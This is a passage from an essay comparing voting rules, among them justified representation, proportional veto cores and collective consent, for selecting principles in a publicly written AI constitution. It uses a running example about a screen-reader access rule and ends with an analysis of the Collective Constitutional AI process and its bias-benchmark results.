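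In this case, replacing one of the ten general rules with the access rule lowers the total Remesh score by only 8 percent. With the voters in opinion groups A and B as before, each general rule scores 0.90 and the access rule scores 0.19, so the total falls from 9.0 to 8.29.

Revel and colleagues prove that requiring justified representation (JR) can cut the total bridging score of a ten-item list to a tenth of its maximum. The loss is smaller if the participants divide into a few groups and the members of each group all approve at least one comment in common. One comment per group is then enough to satisfy JR, and the highest-scoring comments can fill the other places. With two such groups and ten places, the list keeps at least 80 percent of the maximum score.

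Satisfying JR sacrifices little partly because JR is a weak requirement. On all ten questions that Revel and colleagues tested with recorded votes, one or two comments were enough to satisfy it. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, point out that if two very popular opinions on a list of seven meet the requirement, proportionality doesn't affect the choice of the other five.

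### Balanced justified representation

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, wanted a criterion stricter than JR but without the side effects they saw in extended JR. In their example, two people choose two statements. Each person has a favourite that she rates 3 and the other rates 0, and there are two blander statements that both rate 2. The bland pair gives each person a total of 4 points and the two favourites give each only 3, so extended JR rules out the favourites. Fish and colleagues think the favourites describe these two people better, and they warn that adding up ratings in this way leads to lists of "vague, inoffensive statements".

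Their alternative, balanced JR, matches each person to one statement on the list, with the same number of people for every statement (n/k, rounded up or down). The list passes if there is some way of doing this that leaves no group with a valid objection. A group has a valid objection if

- it has at least n/k members,
- they all rate some statement at or above a certain level, and
- each of them is matched to a statement that she rates below that level.

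Fish and colleagues also give a procedure that always produces such a list. It finds the statement that a full quota of people rate as highly as possible and adds it to the list. It then matches the statement to the quota of people who rate it highest, sets them aside and repeats the process with everyone else. In their pilots, a language model also wrote the statements.

Suppose the disabled voters rate the access rule at 5 and every general rule at 3, while everyone else rates the general rules at 4 and the access rule at 1. If the list has ten general rules, every disabled voter is matched to a rule she rates at 3. All 100 disabled voters rate the access rule at 5, so they have a valid objection, and only adding the access rule resolves it. If it replaces one of the general rules, the 100 can be matched to it. The remaining 900 voters divide among nine general rules that they like equally,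 so nobody else has a valid objection.

With a plain approval ballot instead of ratings, the 100 could be matched to general rules they approve, and their objection would disappear.

Balanced JR also handles exaggeration better than adding up points does. On the earlier 0-to-10 ballot, a few supporters of the honesty rule could defeat the access rule by inflating their scores. Under balanced JR, the other 900 voters can rate honesty as high as they like without affecting the objection, which depends only on how the 100 rate the rules. But the 100 can exaggerate too, since any quota of people who agree to give one rule the top rating and all the others a low one can force that rule onto the list.

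The sharp cut-off remains, so ninety-nine disabled voters would have no claim unless someone else joined them, and that person would have to rate the access rule at 4 or more and her own matched rule lower. Even a full 100 can be unable to object, because they need a common rating level. Suppose 50 of them rate the access rule at 5 and the general rules at 3, while the other 50 rate more cautiously and give 3 and 1. Everyone prefers the access rule by two points, but the objection fails because no single level is above all their ratings of the general rules and at or below all their ratings of the access rule. Fish and colleagues considered dropping the common level and letting a group object whenever each member would be better off, but they found cases in which no list could satisfy that stricter rule.

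Balanced JR fits an AI constitution less well than the task it was designed for, in which each statement is treated as a complete viewpoint on a topic and one good match is enough for each person. The rules in a constitution apply to everyone at once, so a blind user who is matched to the access rule still needs the model to be honest. The rating scale also measures how well a statement captures a person's view, so an organiser who wanted to measure intensity would have to ask how much the rule matters to that person.

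Hafid and colleagues have since added a diversity requirement to balanced JR, to keep near-duplicates off short lists. They measure how alike two statements are by the share of voters who treat both the same way, and shared disapproval counts as much as shared approval. This could work against minorities. Suppose that, of 1,000 voters, 100 approve a rule about screen readers, a different 100 approve a rule about prayer times, and the other 800 approve neither. Because those 800 treat the two rules the same way, the rules would count as near-duplicates at the setting Hafid and colleagues use, and one of them could lose a place that no group was guaranteed.

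### Incomplete votes

All these definitions assume that everyone has voted on every statement. In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, participants voted on only about 10 of the 197 statements on average. Gaps this large are a particular problem for JR, because the organiser has to know whether the people who support one statement approve anything else on the list. If one person votes on the access rule and another on the honesty rule, their answers don't show whether the two rules have the same supporters.

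Halpern and colleagues worked out how many questions an organiser must ask to satisfy JR. They began with an unrealistically favourable case, in which an organiser who asks about a few statements learns how many people in the whole population would cast each combination of votes on them. Even then, an organiser who fixes all the questions in advance can fall far short of JR.

In the simplest example, the list has two places and each question covers two statements. Half the voters approve only statement 1, and the other half approve both statement 2 and statement 3. JR requires statement 1, since otherwise half the voters would have no statement they approve on the list. But all three statements have exactly 50 percent approval, so the organiser can tell them apart only by asking about two of them together. If these three are at unknown positions among m statements, a plan of questions fixed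 in advance has to cover a substantial share of all possible pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of m.

With longer lists, the pattern can be harder to detect. For six places, the paper gives an example with seven statements that the organiser can't tell apart without asking about three of them at once, which takes on the order of m³ questions. A computer search for worse patterns raised this to m¹¹, which is about 10²⁵ for 197 statements. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, and these voting patterns are contrived, but a method that guarantees JR must satisfy it for them too.

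Adaptive questioning avoids this by using early answers to choose later questions. The organiser starts with any list of k statements and shows new participants that list along with some other statements. The software uses their votes to estimate how much each statement not on the list would add to the PAV score. It adds the one that would raise the score most, removes the one whose loss lowers the score least, and shows the revised list to the next participants. It can stop when no statement outside the list would add as much as 1/k to the average score per voter, because the paper proves that such a list satisfies extended JR.

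The same test confirms the results for the access rule. With ten places and 1,000 voters, the threshold is a total of 100 points. If the disabled voters approve nine of the ten general rules on the list, even an extra rule that everybody approved would add only 92 points, so the list satisfies extended JR. If they approve none of the ten, the access rule would add 108 points, which is above the threshold.

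In the realistic case, where each question reaches one randomly chosen voter, the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. The guarantee is still far from practical if taken literally, because the published formula gives roughly 600 billion voters for 197 statements, ten places, 20 votes per person and 95 percent confidence. That figure is an upper limit, and in simulations on recorded votes an improved version of the method usually met the extended JR standard with 1,000 voters or fewer.

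The theorem also requires each participant to vote on more statements than the list has places. A group of 2 percent needs a list of at least 50 places to reach the quota, so everyone would have to vote on more than 50 statements. The organiser has to control which statements people see, and the guarantee doesn't cover statements submitted too late for enough people to vote on them. The Polis formula for choosing the next statement favours statements that early voters liked. An adaptive method based on PAV would instead favour statements that appeal to people who approve of few statements on the current list, which would give a minority's rule a much better chance of reaching its supporters.

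### Rules that conflict

A proportional list can contain contradictory rules. One tenth of the voters might claim a place for a rule that the model must always describe images, and another tenth for a rule that it must never do so unless asked. Ordinary justified representation would allow both rules on the list.

Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023), in *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, extend the criteria to elections in which some options cannot be chosen together. Other voters may propose any set of compatible statements, T. A group deserves ℓ statements if, for every such set, either it can add ℓ statements that all its members approve without causing a conflict, or its share of the voters is greater than

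ℓ ÷ (|T| + ℓ)

where |T| is the number of statements in T. If a group of 100 wants a rule that directly contradicts one popular rule, then T contains one statement and the threshold is 1/2. The group has 10 percent of the voters, so it has no claim. But suppose there are ten separate either-or questions, and the same 100 people disagree with everyone else on all ten. They then deserve to get their way on one of them.

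Masařík and colleagues prove that a list meeting this standard always exists, whatever the conflicts are. Finding one is harder, because PAV keeps its guarantee only when the conflicts have a regular structure in which, roughly speaking, every statement takes up the same amount of room. One broad rule that conflicts with two mutually compatible specific rules breaks that structure. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) likewise finds that the classical criteria fall short when decisions are interconnected, and it adapts the JR family to them.

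Both approaches need someone to declare which rules conflict. This is easy when one rule negates another, but harder when rules conflict only in some conversations, as honesty and kindness do. Whoever decides could also keep a minority's rule off the list by calling it incompatible with a popular one.

### Rules that most people reject

A more serious objection is that JR counts only approvals. If 100 of the 1,000 voters approve only a rule telling the model to disparage a religious minority, and the other 900 all reject it, JR requires a list of ten rules to include it. A company could not defend such a list, which would harm some of the people proportionality is supposed to help.

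*Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to treat a vote against a statement, and names the public constitution made by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project as one possible use.

One is to let opponents cancel out supporters. A group can claim a statement only if its members still make up a quota after we subtract everyone who disapproves of that statement. To find a list that respects these claims, the paper gives every voter an equal share of a budget of k units and lets supporters pool their money to buy statements. Only statements with more supporters than opponents are for sale, and the price is

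supporters ÷ (supporters − opponents)

In the paper's example, 60 of 100 voters approve two sets of statements. The other 40 reject one of those sets and approve a third set of their own. Each statement in the rejected set costs 60 ÷ (60 − 40) = 3 units, and every other statement costs 1. With ten places to fill, the 60 buy six statements from the set that the 40 did not reject, and the 40 buy four of their own.

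This keeps out the hostile rule, which has 900 opponents and only 100 supporters, but it also makes the access rule easy to block. Suppose again that the disabled voters approve nothing else, and that the other 900 spend their whole budget on nine general rules. If nobody opposes the access rule, it costs 1 unit, which is exactly what the 100 have between them. A single opponent raises the price to 1.005, which is more than they have, and the tenth place stays empty because the other voters have no budget left. In the earlier version of the example, 180 people disagreed with the access rule and 630 passed. With that much opposition, a group with nothing else on the list would need 280 members to claim the place.

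The method at least separates indifference from opposition, which the Polis score barely does. It penalises a rule that 810 people pass on no more than a rule that everyone supports. The result would therefore depend heavily on whether people who don't need a screen reader click pass or disagree, which an organiser could influence with a line of instructions.

Under the other approach, excluding a statement that voters reject counts as much as including one they approve. Kraiczy and colleagues consider this more natural for selecting statements. They recommend letting opponents cancel out supporters for elected bodies and public budgets, where people need the result to include something that represents them. An AI constitution is a list of statements, but disabled users also need it to include some that represent them.

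When blocking a rule counts as a success, it weakens a group's claim to further successes. If the 100 disabled voters reject one rule that is not on the list, PAV counts that as one success for them. The access rule then adds 50 points for them instead of 100. With 9 more from its other supporters, it loses to the tenth general rule by 59 to 90.

Rejecting a statement can weaken a group's influence even if that statement never had a chance. In the paper's example, five voters have one place to fill. Three approve statement b and reject statement a, which nobody supports, while the other two approve statement c. Under one of the methods the paper adapts, voters earn money at a steady rate and can spend it on electing or blocking statements. The three spend theirs on blocking a, and c wins before they can save enough for b. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore propose versions that ignore a rejection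 when the statement would have lost anyway. Without that correction, a disabled participant who disagreed with every hostile statement she saw would make it harder to get the rule she needed.

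## Voting rules that give minorities a veto

Another branch of voting theory studies how a group can keep options off a list, rather than how it can get them on, as in justified representation. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a procedure to protect individuals from unfair treatment. Each voter proposes one option, the status quo counts as another, and the voters take turns striking out the option they like least. The one option that remains is nobody's least favourite. But the result depends on who goes first, and the procedure needs exactly one more option than there are voters.

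### Moulin's proportional veto

In 1981 Hervé Moulin extended the idea from individuals to groups. With m options and n voters, a group of t voters can rule out

⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank a first, b second and c last, and the other 40 rank b first, c second and a last. Option a would win a majority vote. Under Moulin's formula, the 40 can rule out one option (3 × 40/100 is 1.2, which rounds up to 2, minus 1), so they remove a. The 60 can also rule out one, and they remove c, which leaves b. Whether b is the better choice depends on what people are voting on. If b were a president, 60 percent of the public would constantly oppose her. But if the options were settlements of an armed conflict, a would be unlikely to stop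 the violence.

With 20 options and 1,000 voters, 100 people can rule out one option, because 20 × 100/1,000 is 2 and the formula subtracts 1. The smallest group that can rule out anything has 51 members, just over n/m, which is 50 here. A group blocks an option if every member prefers all the options in some set B to it, and the number of options outside B is no more than the group can rule out. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no group blocks. Moulin's veto belongs to any group of voters that is large and united enough, whereas some national constitutions give vetoes to named communities.

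The core always contains at least one option. Ianovski and Kondratev prove this with a method for finding one. They represent each option as a cake, and every voter eats one cake per unit of time. Voters start with the option they like least and, when it is gone, move on to the worst one left. With m options and n voters, the cakes last for m/n units of time, and the last one to disappear wins.

Suppose t voters could block this winner because they all prefer every option in B to it. None of them would eat any option in B while the winner remained, so they would spend the whole time eating options outside B and would eat mt/n cakes in total. But at most ⌈mt/n⌉ − 1 options are outside B, which is less than mt/n. The voters can't eat more cake than there is, so no group can block the winner.

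Moulin also showed that no rule that treats all voters alike can give them more veto power than this without sometimes blocking every option. The core can still be large. When many voters rank a few options at random, about half survive on average. An organiser would therefore use the core as a filter, then choose among the remaining options another way, perhaps with a bridging score.

The formula is vulnerable to duplicates. Suppose the 20 options include the speed rule, which tells the model to leave out image descriptions, and 100 disabled voters rank it last. They can block it. If somebody then submits two rewordings of it, there are 22 options and the 100 voters can block only two, so one version remains. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) extends the core to voters and options with unequal weights. An organiser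 could use such weights to count the three versions as one option, but would have to decide which statements mean the same thing.

A more basic difficulty is that the core requires everyone to rank all the options. Polis participants don't rank the statements, and most vote on only a fraction of them.

### A veto for approval ballots

Turning approval votes into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily can produce a winner that nobody approves. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, give an example with three voters and four options. The first voter approves b and c, the second b and d, and the third c and d. Nobody approves a. Suppose each voter's ranking puts option a in third place and the other option she rejects last. Each voter then vetoes her last-placed option. Together they remove b, c and d, so a wins.

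One version of the veto gives more power to voters who approve a larger share of the options. If a group makes up more than a share 1 − s of the voters, and each member approves at least a share s of the options, the winner is always an option that at least one member approves. The group can therefore block any option that all its members reject, even if they approve different options.

One simple rule achieves this for every value of s. Each voter has as many points as there are options and divides them equally among the options she rejects. The option with the fewest points wins. With 20 options, someone who rejects only the speed rule gives it 20 points, while someone who rejects ten rules gives each of them 2. A thousand voters give at most 20,000 points in total, an average of 1,000 per option, so the winner can't have more than 1,000. If 51 people reject only the speed rule, it gets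 at least 1,020 points and cannot win. Under ordinary approval voting, people who reject only one of the 20 options have a guaranteed veto only if they make up more than 51 percent of the voters.

Halpern and colleagues suggest that when flexible voters do reject something, they may find it strongly unacceptable. Approval ballots alone therefore give the rule a rough indication of intensity. But they also warn that a voter's flexibility can depend on the options available. If party A runs 20 candidates and party B runs two, supporters of A will approve more candidates without being any more open-minded. The same could happen in a consultation where most statements reflect the majority's concerns. A disabled participant who rejects five inaccessible designs has only a fifth as much weight against each as she would have if she rejected only one.

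The rule is also a poor fit for online deliberation, where participants write the statements. Blair and colleagues started their work on bridging with this rule but abandoned it because a statement and its negation can both appear. If every statement has its opposite on the list, a consistent voter approves half of them. All voters then count as equally flexible, so the rule becomes ordinary approval voting. A group of disabled voters would then have to make up more than half of the electorate to be sure of blocking anything.

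The protection also weakens when the result is a list. Suppose that each of 1,000 voters rejects one of 20 rules, and that each rule has 50 opponents. For any list of ten rules, 500 voters will each reject one rule on it. So no method can guarantee that every group of 500 includes someone who approves the whole list. The criterion treats these 500 voters as one group although they object to different rules, so it can't guarantee much to a smaller group united against one rule.

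Halpern and colleagues also consider a milder guarantee, that someone in the group approves at least one item on the list. They prove that for lists of two or more items, no method can always give the best possible version of this guarantee at every level of flexibility and also satisfy justified representation.

### Collective consent

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, drop the assumption that something has to win. Voters rate the options and also say which ones they accept. The result is a list of the options that society consents to, from which somebody later chooses. It can have any length and can even be empty. The paper gives three grounds for withholding consent from an option:

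- too few voters accept it,
- it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or
- a clearly better option is available.

A simple approval threshold gives a veto to any group above a certain size. If an option needs approval from 90 percent of 1,000 voters, a group of 101 can block everything it dislikes, while a group of 100 can't be sure of blocking anything. The threshold doesn't distinguish scattered, lukewarm opposition from a united minority that ranks the option near the bottom.

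For the second ground, Dong and colleagues adapt Moulin's core. A group blocks an option if none of its members accepts it and

group size ÷ number of voters > share of options that the group does not unanimously prefer to it

If the group's members rank all 20 options in the same order, the share on the right is 1/20 for their worst option, 2/20 for their second worst, and so on. A group of 100 out of 1,000 voters can block its worst option, since 0.1 is more than 0.05, but not its second worst, since the share there is also 0.1.

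This rule still lets through options that nobody accepts. In the example with three voters and four options, it removes b, c and d and leaves a. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that compares the group with the people who accept the option:

group size ÷ number of voters who accept the option > the same share

If all the other 900 voters accept an option, the left side is 100/900, or 0.11, and the group can block the option if they rank it among their two worst. If only 500 accept it, the left side is 0.2 and the group can block it if they rank it among their three worst. When more than half of the voters reject an option, the left side is above 1, so they can block it wherever they rank it.

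In the small example, two voters accept b and the third ranks it last. One divided by two is more than 1/4, so the third voter blocks b. The other two voters block c and d in the same way. The rule automatically excludes a because nobody accepts it, so society consents to nothing. Dong and colleagues think it would also be reasonable to consent to b, c and d if the application calls for less than proportional protection.

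The approval-weighted version also prevents an option from getting through because more people oppose it, which can happen under the basic rule. Suppose 51 of 1,000 voters block the option they rank last out of 20, and then 50 more voters join who also reject it but rank it in the middle. Under the basic rule, the 51 are now too small a share of the 1,050 voters to block it. Under the approval-weighted version, the option stays blocked because the new opponents don't change the number of voters who accept it.

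The third ground is better suited to choosing between answers to the same question than to choosing a set of rules. In its strict form, if there is an option that everyone accepts, every option that anyone rejects is eliminated. In an AI constitution, unanimous support for the honesty rule would therefore eliminate the access rule if anyone rejected it, even though a company could follow both.

Dong and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets. In one, people ranked four AI-written responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark responses as unacceptable. A majority threshold let through at least one response that a minority was entitled to block in 50 of the 319 cases. The basic veto rule let through a response that lacked majority acceptance in 52 cases. The approval-weighted version did neither, as its definition guarantees. With only four responses, however, a group needed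 more than a quarter of the voters to block one under the basic rule, so the test has little bearing on small minorities.

### Votes against statements on a fixed-length list

Kraiczy and colleagues, whose paper first circulated as *Proportionality in Thumbs Up and Down Voting*, propose a veto for lists of a fixed length. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, a group united in rejecting a set of statements can limit how many of them get onto the list. However, the veto doesn't let the group keep out the one statement it fears most.

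The version with prices, in which opponents make a statement more expensive, shows the difference. In the example with 1,000 voters, 860 approve the speed rule and 140 reject it, 95 of them disabled. The rule's price is 860 ÷ (860 − 140), or 1.19 units instead of 1. If the list has ten places, its supporters have 8.6 units, more than enough to buy it.

### How these vetoes differ from the one in a bridging score

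Bridging scores also give groups a veto, but under very different conditions. The table is for 1,000 voters and 20 proposed rules, assuming the voters in each blocking group have the same preferences.

| Method | Who can block | Smallest group that can block a rule | Rules that 100 voters can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis score | Opinion groups found by the software | No fixed minimum, though very small groups have less effect | All, if they form an opinion group |
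| Remesh score | Groups the organiser has named | No minimum | All, if the organiser has named them |
| 90 percent approval threshold | Anyone who rejects the rule | 101 | None |
| Moulin's core | Anyone who ranks the rule near the bottom | 51 | 1 |
| Approval-weighted core | Anyone who rejects the rule and ranks it near the bottom | 48, if everyone else accepts it | 2, if everyone else accepts them |

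Minorities scattered across opinion groups gain the most from an explicit veto. Under the Polis score, disabled voters spread across two groups can do almost nothing to stop the speed rule. But under either core, the 95 who reject it can block it if they also rank it last, whatever their other opinions.

The size requirement is also easier to meet than the quota for justified representation, because it depends on the number of statements proposed, not the number of places on the list. A group with 2 percent of the voters reaches the quota only if the list has 50 or more places, but it gets one veto once there are more than 50 proposals. Such a group could rule out three statements if all 197 from the Uber conversation were included, but only one if just the 98 that moderators kept were included. Merging similar statements therefore reduces the number of vetoes small groups have.

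Bridging scores don't limit how often a group can block. On Polis, an opinion group can vote down every statement, and each rejection counts equally. In Moulin's core, a group has limited vetoes and must save them for what it finds worst. This makes its objections more informative, but a minority that faces five harmful rules may be able to stop only one.

### Why a veto cannot add a missing rule

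Blocking the speed rule doesn't make the model describe images. Even if the disabled voters blocked a proposed rule that products need not work with screen readers, the constitution would still contain no rule about screen readers.

A veto can even make it harder to include a minority's concern, because the majority has a veto too. In the earlier example, 190 people approve the access rule and 810 don't. Under Moulin's formula, the 810 can veto 16 of the 20 proposed rules. If they all prefer the ten general rules to the access rule, they block it. The approval-weighted core also excludes the access rule, because fewer than half of the voters approve it.

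The outcome depends heavily on what the ballot asks. Of those 810 voters, 630 passed and only 180 disagreed. Someone who passes on a rule about screen readers might still say yes if asked whether she could accept it. If all 630 did so, 820 people would accept the access rule, and the 180 opponents could block it under the approval-weighted core only if they all put it among their four worst. But acceptance would only make the rule eligible. Disabled voters would still need another way to get it chosen, such as applying justified representation to the rules that are not vetoed.

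Voting on complete drafts of a constitution would help only a little. A minority could veto a draft for lacking the access rule, but if ten of the 20 drafts lacked it, 100 out of 1,000 voters could veto only one of those ten.

### Deadlock and strategic blocking

If many groups can block options, they may block all of them. Moulin's formula limits each group's veto power so that at least one option survives, but this guarantee is easy to lose. Halpern and colleagues consider two voters who rank three options, one as a, b, c and the other as c, b, a. If a group could block any option that each member ranks below enough others, even when members disagree about which others, the two voters together could veto b as well as a and c. Requiring them to agree keeps b in the core.

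Dong and colleagues allow an empty result, since society may have good reason to reject every option. This is reasonable for a review board that can turn down all the proposed treatments. But a company that trains a model has to give it some behaviour, so an empty result would return the decision to the company. Mueller includes the status quo among the options, which is more useful here because it makes people compare each proposal with what will happen if they agree on nothing.

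Voters may also misuse their vetoes. Someone who expects others to block the rule she hates most could rank a popular rule last to try to remove that too. Ianovski and Kondratev cite earlier work on procedures in which voters take turns to veto. It found that voters can sometimes do better by voting dishonestly, but that equally shrewd voters can be expected to choose the same winner as honest ones. This is somewhat reassuring, although participants in a public consultation are unlikely to be equally shrewd.

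They also study a voter who judges the core by the worst option in it. A computer can quickly work out whether such a voter would gain by misreporting her ranking, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation. But almost any voting rule can be manipulated. An older theorem shows that if a rule can select any option and can't be manipulated, whether voters judge a set of winners by its best or its worst member, then it must let one person dictate the result. Dong and colleagues assume truthful voting and leave incentives for later work.

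When vetoes are limited, voters who block one proposal have fewer vetoes left for others. Suppose 100 disabled voters with one veto threatened to remove the honesty rule unless others supported the access rule. To carry out the threat, they would have to give up their protection against the speed rule.

Limits and honest voting don't protect against a minority that is sincerely hostile, because all these methods treat voters alike and ignore their reasons. With 20 proposed rules, 51 people out of 1,000 who rank the access rule last can remove it under either core, even if the other 949 all want it. To prevent that, an organiser would have to decide, outside the vote, which concerns deserve protection and exempt the rules that address them from the veto.

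## A public constitution for an AI model: what the votes kept and left out

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the American public to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they tried to make as few decisions as possible outside the vote to avoid biasing the result, and used Polis votes and the GAC score to choose the principles. They then trained a model on these principles, to their knowledge the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. The model is long out of date, but the organisers published the votes and the final list, so we can follow several minority concerns through much of the process.

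### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults, chosen to represent the US population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter wouldn't skew the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about generative AI and discussed it.

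According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the team considered other ways of recruiting, including starting from groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. It preferred a representative sample, which gives a small group only its share of the population.

The organisers supplied 21 seed statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also made more work for anyone who came with a single demand. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions by itself, and 275 statements remained.

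One of its criteria is a particular problem for accessibility, because moderators removed statements about the product's capabilities rather than its values, and requests that a constitution couldn't put into effect. They rejected "The AI should be up to date with all current events" for this reason. They could also have rejected the access rule from the earlier examples, which requires products to work with screen readers, because screen-reader support depends largely on the website or app around the model. A rule that the model should describe images would have had a better chance. Both accounts give only a few examples of rejected statements, and none concerns disability.

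Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the remaining statements by GAC. They counted 95 separate ideas in the constitution that Anthropic was already using for Claude, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. The lowest score among them was 0.723. Three people then merged similar statements, and the team reworded the results as 75 principles, most beginning "Choose the response that".

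The length of an older document therefore determined how low a minority's statement could rank and still be included. The researchers matched that length because they knew their training method worked with a list of about that size and density, and they acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. They also mention the alternative of keeping every statement and using its score to decide how often training draws on it. A statement scoring 0.3 would then have had a third of the influence of one scoring 0.9, instead of none.

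### What a score of 0.723 requires

With two opinion groups, GAC is the product of their agreement rates. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed 85 percent agreement in each (the square root of 0.723 is 0.85). If one group was unanimous, the other still had to reach 72 percent, so no statement could get in with less than 72 percent support overall.

Polis counts passes in the total, so a statement failed if more than 28 percent of either group clicked "Pass / Unsure", even if nobody opposed it. Huang and colleagues didn't analyse which statements people tended to pass on, although they point out that the published data would allow it.

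The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell short of the cutoff, some probably by very little. A statement with 84 percent agreement in both groups scores 0.71 and fails, so its absence from the constitution doesn't show that the public rejected it.

Chance also affected the result. If the votes were spread evenly over 275 statements, each statement would have about 139 votes, or 70 from each opinion group if the groups were the same size. With 70 voters, a true agreement rate of 85 percent can easily be measured as 77 or 93 percent, and the margin of error on the score is about ±0.10. The cut-off was close to the median, so another sample of the same public could have produced a noticeably different list.

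### What happened to statements about minorities

The disability statements suggest that bridging does not always lose minority concerns. Participants submitted three similar statements about how AI should treat people with disabilities. The researchers merged these into one principle, under which the model should prefer the response that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Huang and colleagues report that they merged statements after selection, so all three had presumably passed the cut-off.

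In the worked example with 1,000 voters, only a tenth of the non-disabled participants approved the access rule. In this vote, at least 72 percent of voters in each opinion group must have supported a disability statement, and most of those supporters can't have been disabled. People will evidently support a rule that doesn't benefit them, at least when it is worded generally. The principle also filled a gap, because Anthropic's own constitution had nothing specifically about accessibility.

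But the principle is very general. It doesn't mention any particular disability or specify any concrete behavior, such as describing an image or avoiding a layout that a screen reader garbles. In training, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. If both are ordinary paragraphs of text, a preference for the more "accessible" one may not help the grader much in choosing between them.

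Merging the statements also reduced their weight. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because several people had submitted it. If training draws on every principle equally often, the disability principle accounts for 1.3 percent of the draws, and keeping all three statements would have roughly tripled that. The researchers reduced thirteen statements about honesty and reliability to eight principles, but three about disability to one. The disability statements were more alike, and the merged principle keeps all their adjectives, so merging them further is defensible. Anthropic concedes that keeping duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and says the team isn't sure it made the right trade-off.

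Three of the seed statements concerned disadvantaged groups. They said that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, respect non-Western perspectives, and address historical injustices and systemic biases. None has a counterpart among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. The document also reprints Anthropic's own 58 principles, so readers can compare the two lists.

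| Subject | How it came to a vote | Public constitution | Anthropic's own constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | Three statements from participants | One principle | No specific principle |
| Non-Western perspectives | Seed statement | No principle | Three principles, and one on less industrialised, rich or capitalistic societies |
| Marginalised communities | Seed statement | No principle | No principle using that term |
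| Historical injustice and systemic bias | Seed statement | No principle | No principle on historical injustice; one against social bias |
| Religion | Source statements not reported | One mention, in a list of differences to accept | Freedom of religion, and no discrimination because of it |

The team based seven of the seeds on Anthropic's own constitution, and only the one on non-Western perspectives has no recognisable counterpart in the public constitution. The other six cover threats and aggression, equality, human rights, torture and slavery, conspiracy theories, and danger to humanity.

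Huang and colleagues don't report the votes on the three missing seeds. Their appendix on exclusions lists six examples without scores, and none of the three seeds is among them. If the researchers applied the cut-off consistently, each seed scored below 0.723, so agreement was under 85 percent in at least one opinion group. Such a score could mean that one group firmly rejected the seed, that many people in both groups passed on it, or that it narrowly missed the cut-off.

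Wording may have contributed to the result. Under the disability statements, AI should include people, while under the seed statement about marginalised communities it should put their needs first, which implies that other people's needs come later. A voter could easily accept inclusion but reject priority. This is only a guess, but it would fit the rest of the list, which opposes racism, sexism, bigotry and hate speech and supports treating everyone equally well. The vote gave minorities a good deal of general protection but hardly anything specific to one group.

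The cut-off removed contested statements on a range of subjects. The team tagged eight of its seed statements as potentially controversial, and seven of them have no counterpart in the final list. Besides the three about disadvantaged groups, the seven include statements on free speech, support for democracy, putting the common good before individual rights, and putting individual liberty before collective welfare. Huang and colleagues cite the last two as examples of statements that were left out because the opinion groups did not agree on them.

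The public constitution also left out a participant's statement that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Some minorities will have been glad of that, but Huang and colleagues list the statement among those with low agreement overall, so an ordinary majority vote without bridging would probably have excluded it too.

Religion appears only once in the public constitution, in a principle that favours accepting people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. In the researchers' table of merged statements, the entry for this principle repeats the statements about asking users for clarification, so the original wording is missing. No principle covers religious practice, such as how the model should discuss scripture or answer a question about dietary law. Anthropic's own constitution, which drew on the UN's Universal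 Declaration of Human Rights, includes freedom of religion, but the public constitution has no specific equivalent.

All the participants were American adults, so most of the people covered by Anthropic's four principles on non-Western and less wealthy societies had no vote. No formula for counting votes can give a say to people outside the electorate. Anthropic's employees had added those principles on their own authority but overlooked disabled people, whom the public included, so neither method reliably covered every group.

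### What the bias scores measure

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, with the same data, settings and random seeds. The two models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The clearest difference was on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the context needed to answer it. The model trained on the public constitution had lower bias scores in all nine categories, including disability, religion, race or ethnicity, and nationality.

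Anthropic calls the difference "clear but small" and notes that the reduction was especially large for disability and physical appearance. It suggests that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the disability result. This is plausible, but none of the 75 principles mentions physical appearance, so some of the improvement probably has a more general cause.

One possible explanation is the public constitution's emphasis on impartiality. On a separate test that compares a model's answers with Americans' political opinions, the public model declined to answer more often. Declining to guess is also the unbiased response when a question doesn't contain enough information. If the same tendency affected the BBQ results, the scores would fall in every category, including those for groups the constitution didn't mention.

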